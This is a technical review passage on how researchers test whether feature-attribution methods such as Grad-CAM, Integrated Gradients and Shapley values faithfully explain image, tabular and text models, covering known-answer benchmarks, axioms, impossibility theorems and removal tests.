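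Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduce BAM, a benchmark that requires an attribution method only to score an object higher in a network that needs it than in one that does not, rather than to match an exact answer. They made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, then trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent and raised the scene network's from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. This check largely avoids distribution shift because removing the object restores a real photograph.

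Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. Guided Backpropagation showed little difference, as in the randomisation tests. Yang and Kim also pasted a dog into every scene, which made the dog useless for recognising scenes. A heatmap for the scene network should then give the dog a lower score than the scenery it covers, and Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did this most often.

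In another test, Yang and Kim searched for a dog-shaped patch that left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient scored the region much higher with the patch than without it in over 80 per cent of images. This is weaker evidence of error, because even a correct heatmap could highlight the patch. A patch with no overall effect can contain pixels that raise the class score and others that lower it, and Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores.

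### Rules for letters and boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, control the network's reasoning more closely. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images that may contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random positions. These objects can occur in 12 combinations, and each rule assigns a label to at least eight of them. After training a network, the team checks it on new images of every labelled combination, including images that differ in only one object. One of their seven rules is:

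- If the small box is present, the answer is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it is not.
- If the small box is absent, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

A heatmap counts as correct if it puts more than half of its total score on the objects that the rule uses for that image. When the rule depended on a single object, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM met this threshold on average, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. All the methods got worse when irrelevant objects appeared. When the rule depended on several objects, only one version of LRP met the threshold for every combination tested, and only on one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a viewer could not have worked out from its heatmaps which rule the network had learned.

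The answer key for the more complex rules is open to dispute. Take the rule above and an image with both boxes and the letter B. The output is 1, and changing B to A makes no difference, so Kim and colleagues count the letter as irrelevant. Shapley values depend on what happens when only some of the objects are present:

| Objects present | Output |
|---|---|
| None, or large box only | 0 (assumed, because the rule does not cover these images) |
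| Letter B, with or without the large box | 1 |
| Small box, with or without the letter B | 0 |
| Both boxes, with or without the letter B | 1 |

Averaging over the six orders in which the objects can be added gives 0.5 to the letter, 0.5 to the large box and 0 to the small box. An exact Shapley calculation therefore fails the test, because it assigns half the total to the letter, which the test counts as irrelevant. The letter cannot change the label of this image, but it decides the label when the small box is removed. Some of the poor results on complex rules may come from this difference in how relevance is defined. The difference does not explain why methods got worse when an irrelevant object appeared under a single-object rule, since that object never affects the label, whichever others are present.

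### A class score connected to one photograph

Researchers can build a network so that certain inputs cannot affect a given output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, run the convolutional layers on each photograph separately and give each its own classifier. The class score for the top-left photograph then depends only on that photograph, whatever the network has learned, so any attribution to the other three is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to help detect methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

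The measure is the share of positive attribution A⁺ that falls on the correct photograph:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top left}}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{whole grid}}A^+(p)}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

A small example shows how methods can fail. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two pattern grids with one cell per photograph. A¹ responds to cats and A² to cars:

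$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

There is a cat at the top left and another at the bottom right. The "cat" score for the top-left photograph uses only the top-left cells:

$$S=2A^1_{\text{top left}}-A^2_{\text{top left}}=6$$

The gradient of S is 2 for the top-left cell of A¹, −1 for the top-left cell of A² and zero everywhere else. Multiplying it by the activity gives the top-left photograph 6 and the others nothing. Grad-CAM, however, averages each gradient over all four cells before multiplying, so its weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −1/4 = −0.25:

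$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5A^1-0.25A^2\big)=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the heatmap now falls on a cat that cannot affect the score.

RISE goes wrong for a different reason. Suppose it hides each photograph half the time, and a hidden photograph produces no activity. When the top-left photograph is visible, the output is always 6. When another photograph is visible, the top-left one is also visible half the time, so the output averages 3.

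| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Share on top left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activity, occlusion | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Equal scores everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Using more random masks would not improve RISE's result, but subtracting the average output of 3 from every score would make the heatmap perfect. The ranking is already correct, and a removal test uses only the ranking, so it would not detect this offset.

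Rao and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs on VGG11 and ResNet-18. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect, and occlusion did well. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE located the right photograph for about half of the images and gave noisy results for the rest.

Gradient methods pass easily, because the gradient is zero wherever there is no connection. Guided Backpropagation passes for this reason too, even though it largely ignores a network's later layers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test also cannot measure how well a method distributes its scores within the correct photograph.

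Grad-CAM fails partly because of the separate classifiers. A standard ResNet averages each pattern grid over all positions before classifying the image, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it.

### Comparisons at the same depth, and mosaics

Rao and colleagues also ran a version in which the network sees the whole grid and each class appears only once. Here the gradient methods spread their attribution almost evenly over the four photographs, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing a decision back to the pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when the team applied them at that same layer. Integrated Gradients also matched Grad-CAM when its pixel-level heatmap was blurred over a wide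 area. Blurring helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activity between layers.

In a connected grid, the correct attribution is assumed rather than known, because a dog in one photograph may count as evidence for a similar breed in another. *Focus*, a test by Arias-Duart and colleagues, relies on the same assumption. It measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class in mosaics made from two photographs of that class and two of other classes. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) reused the test's 10,000 ImageNet mosaics with other networks, more attribution methods and additional measures, so it is more an extension than an exact replication.

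The best method depended on the network. LIME came first on ResNet-50 but fifth on VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first. The ranking was fairly consistent from one mosaic to the next, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on VGG11. Both are well above 0.37, the highest value Tomsett and colleagues found for removal tests of four methods, although the methods and images differ. When the mosaics contained two similar breeds of mountain dog, alpha fell to 0.25 and 0.14 respectively.

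A low score on a mosaic can result from the network's errors rather than the attribution method's. The target class was ResNet-50's top prediction for only 63 per cent of the ImageNet mosaics, and VGG11's for 35 per cent. Even a perfect score can be uninformative because, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a method could get one by marking a single pixel in the right photograph.

### Setting the weights by hand

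*AttributionLab* goes further than disconnecting inputs and sets every weight by hand. Its main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common one. To recognise a brightness of exactly N, it combines ReLU units:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, the first expression is 1 when x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. With N = 5, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three of these detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel of a counted colour therefore matters equally, counting in favour of its own colour and against the others, while the background does not matter.

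The test combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area the heatmap covers) into one score, and a method passes if it scores at least 0.5. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into segments. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey, as the reference input or replacement value, but failed with black.

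The methods that fail with a black baseline may still be correct about the network. The researchers can make the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed for, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar images. If black is one of those colours, turning the background black changes the output, so a method that measures from black should give the background a score. The known answer assumes that the dark grey background means "nothing present", but no colour has that meaning in ordinary photographs.

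*AttributionLab* acknowledges that its network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, each colour detector responds only to brightness within one level (out of 255) of its target.

### Removal tests and inspection against the answer key

*AttributionLab* also used its known correct attributions to evaluate three removal tests. It ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the correct attributions and by their scores on each removal test. One of these tests, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of N pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the group's total attribution. The table shows the rank correlation between each removal test's ranking and the ranking based on the correct attributions.

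| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Distribution shift clearly made the removal tests less accurate, and it left the insertion ranking unrelated to the correct one. Even without the shift, the insertion and deletion rankings agreed only moderately with the correct ranking. These results come from an unusual network, so the size of the effect could be quite different in trained classifiers.

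Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, made a similar comparison on trained networks. They added a small, barely visible patch of noise to chest X-rays of patients without pneumonia. When they moved the patch to the X-rays with pneumonia, the network's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero, so it relied on the patch entirely. The patch worked much like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a model's output. They then measured how far each method's highest-scored pixels overlapped with the patch, where 1 is a perfect match:

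| Method | Overlap with the patch |
|---|---|
| DiET | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.528 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.000 |

FullGrad combines gradients from all the layers. DiET, the team's own method, searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves the network's output, and fine-tunes the network so that removing the rest has little effect on the output. Its heatmaps therefore describe the fine-tuned network, although that network made the same predictions as the original on the X-rays.

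DiET did best on both the removal test and the comparison with the answer key, and SHAP did about as well as random scores on both. The two checks gave different results for B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own heatmaps. In a harder version of the handwritten-digit task, with coloured backgrounds and small distracting digits, B-cos matched the correct pixels as well as DiET did (0.465 against 0.461) but did much worse on the removal test. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that B-cos networks are sensitive to changes in the background. If so, B-cos scored poorly on the removal test because of how the network reacted to the altered images, even though its heatmaps were as accurate as DiET's.

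The team also ran the removal test using the correct region, replacing everything outside it with the dataset's average colour. On the digits, this changed the original network's predictions by 0.107 and the fine-tuned network's by 0.027, so even a perfect heatmap would have looked somewhat flawed on the original network. On the X-rays, the change was only 0.003, so the replacement colour had little effect there.

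Inspection did worse than removal tests in these studies. Bhalla and colleagues considered Grad-CAM's heatmaps among the easiest to interpret, but the heatmaps missed the X-ray patch completely. Yang and Kim found it hard to rank methods by looking at examples, although the methods' scores differed clearly.

### Cues that nobody planned

A network can reach high accuracy without using the cue as the researchers intended. Zhou and colleagues checked the bird and dog images from Adebayo and colleagues' study of planted bugs and found that a network trained on them could classify an image when shown only the background or only the animal. A heatmap that marks the animal is therefore not necessarily wrong, and it is doubtful that all the importance belongs on the background, as the test assumes.

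In a simpler example, *AttributionLab* trained a network on images with one object in the centre and another near the edge, each of which indicated the class. The network classified the training images perfectly but performed at chance when shown only the central object, so it had learned to use only the edge object. The training set contained one image per class, so the example shows that a network can ignore an informative object, but not that this is common.

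*AttributionLab* includes the study by Zhou and colleagues among those that cannot guarantee what a network learns. That criticism is only partly fair, because when the labels are random, an accurate network has to get its information from the cue's region. However, we still don't know which part of the region it uses. A network could recognise a watermark by a single letter, and a faithful heatmap would then leave the rest of the watermark blank. This would not lower the share of attribution inside the region, but it would lower a measure of overlap with the whole watermark.

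### Transfer to ordinary networks

The tests disagree about which methods work:

| Test | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted dog should score lower than the scenery it covers | One of the two best | Worse | One of the two best |
| Letters and boxes, single-object rules | Fails on average | Passes on average | Passes on average |
| Noise patch on X-rays | Overlap of 0.017 | Not tested | Overlap of 0.000 |
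| Disconnected grid | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Marks both photographs of the class |
| ImageNet mosaics | Not tested | Mostly close to chance | Best on VGG11 |

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the size of the cue. The objects Yang and Kim pasted in were a third to half the size of the scene, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid, whereas the noise patch on the X-rays was small. The scoring also matters, because Integrated Gradients can do very well when the only errors counted are scores on disconnected photographs, but poorly when a connected network produces noisy scores everywhere.

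Yang and Kim argue that a method which fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. This is reasonable if the cause of the failure also exists in ordinary networks. It often does, but Grad-CAM does poorly on the disconnected grid partly because of the separate classifiers, which a standard ResNet does not have.

Success on synthetic data is harder to generalize than failure. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background of their letters and boxes with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far short of the pass mark, even for single-object rules. They regard the results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because with a textured background, thousands of extra pixels each receive a small share of the attribution.

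Bhalla and colleagues trained another network on the X-rays with the noise patch, adding a penalty that pushed its gradient towards an arbitrary set of pixels in the corner. Accuracy did not fall, but FullGrad's overlap with the patch dropped from 0.528 to 0.004, and DiET's from 0.821 to 0.631. This kind of manipulation is unlikely to happen by accident, but the result shows that a method can find a cue in one network and miss it in another that performs equally well on the same data.

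Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run for this reason. Before using an attribution method on the real model, developers train a similar network on their own data with a planted cue and check whether the method finds it. This keeps the architecture and type of image the same, removing two of the differences that affected the results above. The planted cue should also resemble the one the developers are worried about, because in the bird experiments a method that found one kind of cue often missed another. A watermark is a good stand-in for a hospital tag, but if the concern is a scanner that slightly changes the brightness of the whole image, the planted cue should be a change in brightness.

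## Mathematical results on what attributions can guarantee

A proof applies to every network that meets its conditions, not just the networks that researchers built for a known-answer test. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could isolate an attribution method's errors, so they wrote down properties that a good method should have, called axioms, and looked for a method that has them all.

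### The axioms

Let F be the model's output, x the input and x′ the reference input. The main axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If x and x′ differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their developers built them.
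- **Completeness.** The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and both have the same value in x and the same value in x′, they get equal scores.

The gradient breaks the first axiom in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the slope at x = 2 is zero. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but breaks implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two small networks:

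$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1), measured from (0, 0), each outputs 1. DeepLIFT multiplies together each unit's ratio of output change to input change. In f, the last unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the first unit's input changes by 3 and its output by 2, a ratio of ⅔, and the last unit's ratio is 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

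Sundararajan and colleagues report the same failure for LRP. However, the version of LRP that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks returns (3, −1) for both f and g. It violates completeness instead, because those scores add up to 2, while the output changed by only 1.

### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

The proof follows the output along the straight line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature travels. Adding up these rates gives the total change:

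$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1\frac{d}{dt}F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt=\sum_i R_i$$

Developers can also use the proof to check their computation. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, the program has used too few steps along the line.

The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, and each path gives a different attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's theorem that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They prove that the straight line is the only single path whose method also satisfies symmetry. But they acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, satisfy all these axioms too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) looks for further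 axioms that single out Integrated Gradients.

### The reference input remains open

Every axiom in the list holds for any reference input. In the two-pixel model 2a + 4b, scores measured from black and from mid-grey both satisfy completeness, but they can rank the pixels in opposite orders.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input that contains no signal and whose output is close to zero. An output near zero isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope almost invisibly until its "elephant" score is zero, and the attributions might then reflect the alteration. In their view, a black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, but black may produce cleaner pictures of edges. Preferring black for that reason means judging heatmaps by how plausible they look, even though the developers chose the method itself by proof.

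Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that papers should report them.

### An impossibility theorem

Completeness sounds like a guarantee of reliability. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many common questions it guarantees nothing. The questions concern what happens to the output when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In each case, the user wants to tell two possible behaviours apart, such as "rises" and "falls". The theorem has three conditions:

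- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The reference input, or some of the reference inputs if the method averages over several, lies outside the range of values in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that follow either behaviour inside the range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

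Suppose the user applies any rule that takes in the feature's attribution and picks one of the two behaviours. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance over all models with the second. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the axiom.) The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

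A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 + 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore means that no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than a rule that doesn't use the model.

Suppose a model f has a single feature x, and we want to know how its output behaves as x goes from 0.9 to 1.1. For the input x = 1 and the reference 0, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0).

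| Model | Between 0.9 and 1.1 | f(1) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Falls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Rises, exactly as in A | 1 | 5 | −4 |

A and B behave in opposite ways but get the same attribution. A and C are identical in the range that matters but get attributions of opposite sign, because their outputs differ at 0, far from that range. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding such a function of one feature to a model doesn't change the other features' scores.

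These attributions mislead only people who read them as describing the output near 1, but people do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be true, but the values do not guarantee it.

The plain gradient, which breaks the sensitivity axiom, does better here. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can always detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. The theorem on completeness and linearity shows that these two properties guarantee little. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

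### Whether trained models are the worst case

One objection is that the theorem's standard requires a rule to work on every model in the class, however contrived. A rule could work on nearly all trained networks and still fail because of one odd pair like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training might give real networks a structure that makes attributions more informative, but they offer two kinds of evidence that it often does not.

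The first is a calculation of average performance over a simple family of models, f = axⁿ − x. With n = 2, x = 1, and reference inputs that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the two signs differ for 31 per cent of models, within the range of 25 to 50 per cent that Bilodeau and colleagues report. However, their printed result omits the condition that the reference inputs average zero. With a single reference input of 0.95, the signs differ for only about 0.5 per cent of models, so the error rate depends heavily on how far the reference is from x.

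The second is an experiment. The team trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

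This is good evidence for tabular data. It is less relevant to images, because the features were single pixels and few people want to know what one pixel does. In Zhou and colleagues' known-answer test, which used whole regions, SHAP favoured the correct region, though far from perfectly. Attributions do carry some information about trained networks, although no theorem establishes how much.

### Asking the model directly

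Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether ten watermark pixels matter, a program gives them many random values within the range of interest and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a set amount. The test's reliability is guaranteed if there is a limit on how fast the output can change as the pixel values change. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1 per cent in the output with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is better suited to testing a few suspected features than to searching for important ones among many.

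Adebayo and colleagues tested the model's behavior directly by pasting in a hospital tag. This test needs no attribution method, but someone has to suspect the tag first.

### A feature that the model needs and the data do not link to the answer

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what the model does and asks whether attributions reveal it. A model with two inputs shows that people can know the formula completely and still disagree about the correct attribution. Let z be the signal to predict, either 1 or −1, and let η be noise unrelated to it:

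$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad f=x_1-x_2=z$$

The model is always right. The input x₂ contains only noise, so nobody could predict z from it better than by guessing. But the model cannot do without it:

| z | η | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output with x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

In the second row, removing x₂ reverses the prediction. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age then gets a high score although it has no relation to the disease. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial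 data were also suppressor variables.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed common methods on a slightly more general version of this example, where the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear model then gives the suppressor −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input. With a correlation of 0.9 and three times as much noise in x₁, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score. A simple removal test also gives it a non-zero score, so the methods' scores would count as faithful under that test.

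A method called Pattern scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example above, the score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

### Two definitions of a correct attribution

Haufe and colleagues argue that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies this standard and treats any credit to x₂ as a false positive. If an input instead counts as important when the model's output depends on it, a score of zero for x₂ is wrong.

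Each definition suits different users. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) mentions a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. A sensor that the model uses only to cancel noise would point the surgeon to the wrong place. But an engineer deciding which sensors the model can do without needs to know that the model uses that sensor. Haufe and colleagues recognise this second need, and say that no existing method can serve every purpose. They also warn that a high score for sex or race in a hiring model does not show whether the model exploits that attribute or uses it to remove its influence from other inputs.

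Whether the output changes with x₂ depends on what makes x₂ change. If the noise increases by 1, both inputs increase by 1 and the output stays the same, but if only the recorded value of x₂ increases by 1, the output falls by 1. A removal test changes only the recorded value, so it produces combinations of inputs that the real source of the data never would.

The same choice arises in computing Shapley values, where absent features must be filled in. The filled-in values can be drawn without regard to the features that are present, or they can be values that normally accompany those features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. However, Wilming and colleagues show that the second option still gives the suppressor x₂ a score, because x₂ adds information once x₁ is known. They also point out that real suppressors are rarely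 completely unrelated to the target, and that the right score is unclear when they are related.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on the first feature and the other on the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the models, so it isn't stable. Declaring a tie makes the ranking stable, but it is then incomplete because it doesn't order the pair.

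### Three standards of faithfulness that disagree

Criteria that concern only the model's behaviour can still disagree. Earlier experiments found that removal tests often rank attribution methods differently, possibly because of noise or unfamiliar images. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three widely used criteria can conflict even when neither is present. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is a model and an input for which the criteria rank two explanations in opposite orders.

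- **Infidelity** measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in output when only the top features remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in output when the top features are removed. Higher is better.

The example has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, the output is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. The two features with the highest scores count as the top features.

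| Scores for the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is mistaken. A list of scores can be read as predicting changes, as naming features that are enough for the output, or as naming features that the output needs, and each criterion checks a different one of these claims. Choosing between the criteria requires a reason based on the setting in which people will use the explanation.

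### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on a legal requirement. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

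The axioms left the choice of reference open, but the purpose of the notice helps with it. The lender uses the notice to explain why it refused an application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. One method in the official guidance compares them with people at or just above the passing score. These considerations favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure.

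The setting is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Improvement if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
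| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor. This is partly because completeness requires the shares to add up to the total of 9.5, so the two interacting factors must split their joint effect of 4. The figures in the last column, by contrast, add up to 13.5.

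Ranking by the last column can also fail. If a penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, and both were, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open, but ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why dividing joint effects should matter more than pointing applicants to errors.

### Where proof can replace experiments

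A proof can replace an experiment when the question is about an attribution method's formula. For example, a proof can settle whether exact Integrated Gradients scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input, and whether they differ between models A and B in the table above. The program that computes the scores still needs testing. A coding error distorted the first published randomisation results for Guided Backpropagation, and proofs about the formula would not have revealed it.

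A proof also cannot establish that a formal definition captures what people want to know. Haufe and colleagues accept this and would begin by asking users what information they need. Researchers would then turn those needs into a definition, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Before anyone could prove that a method gives the right reasons for the credit notice, the lender would have to decide whether the notice should mainly divide responsibility for the refusal or help applicants find mistakes.

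## Removing tokens and internal components in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its heatmaps are usually coloured text. Researchers check them the same way they check heatmaps of photographs, by inspecting them and by removing parts of the input.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set up a benchmark that allows both checks. It consists of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. For the removal check, it uses two of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues later compared. Here m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and r stands for the words that an attribution method ranks highest:

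$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. The results for film reviews were:

| Scores from | Agreement with the marked passages | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
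| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched people's judgments best on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. Someone choosing the method whose highlighted words looked most sensible would therefore often have chosen the one that did worst on removal. But the removal test favors LIME, which computes its scores by deleting words, just as removal tests on photographs favor RISE.

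### Text with words missing

Removal tests produce sentence fragments, which are rare in the training data of a classifier trained on complete sentences. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. Every altered input is then the same single symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it and every attribution score computed from that output depend largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings.

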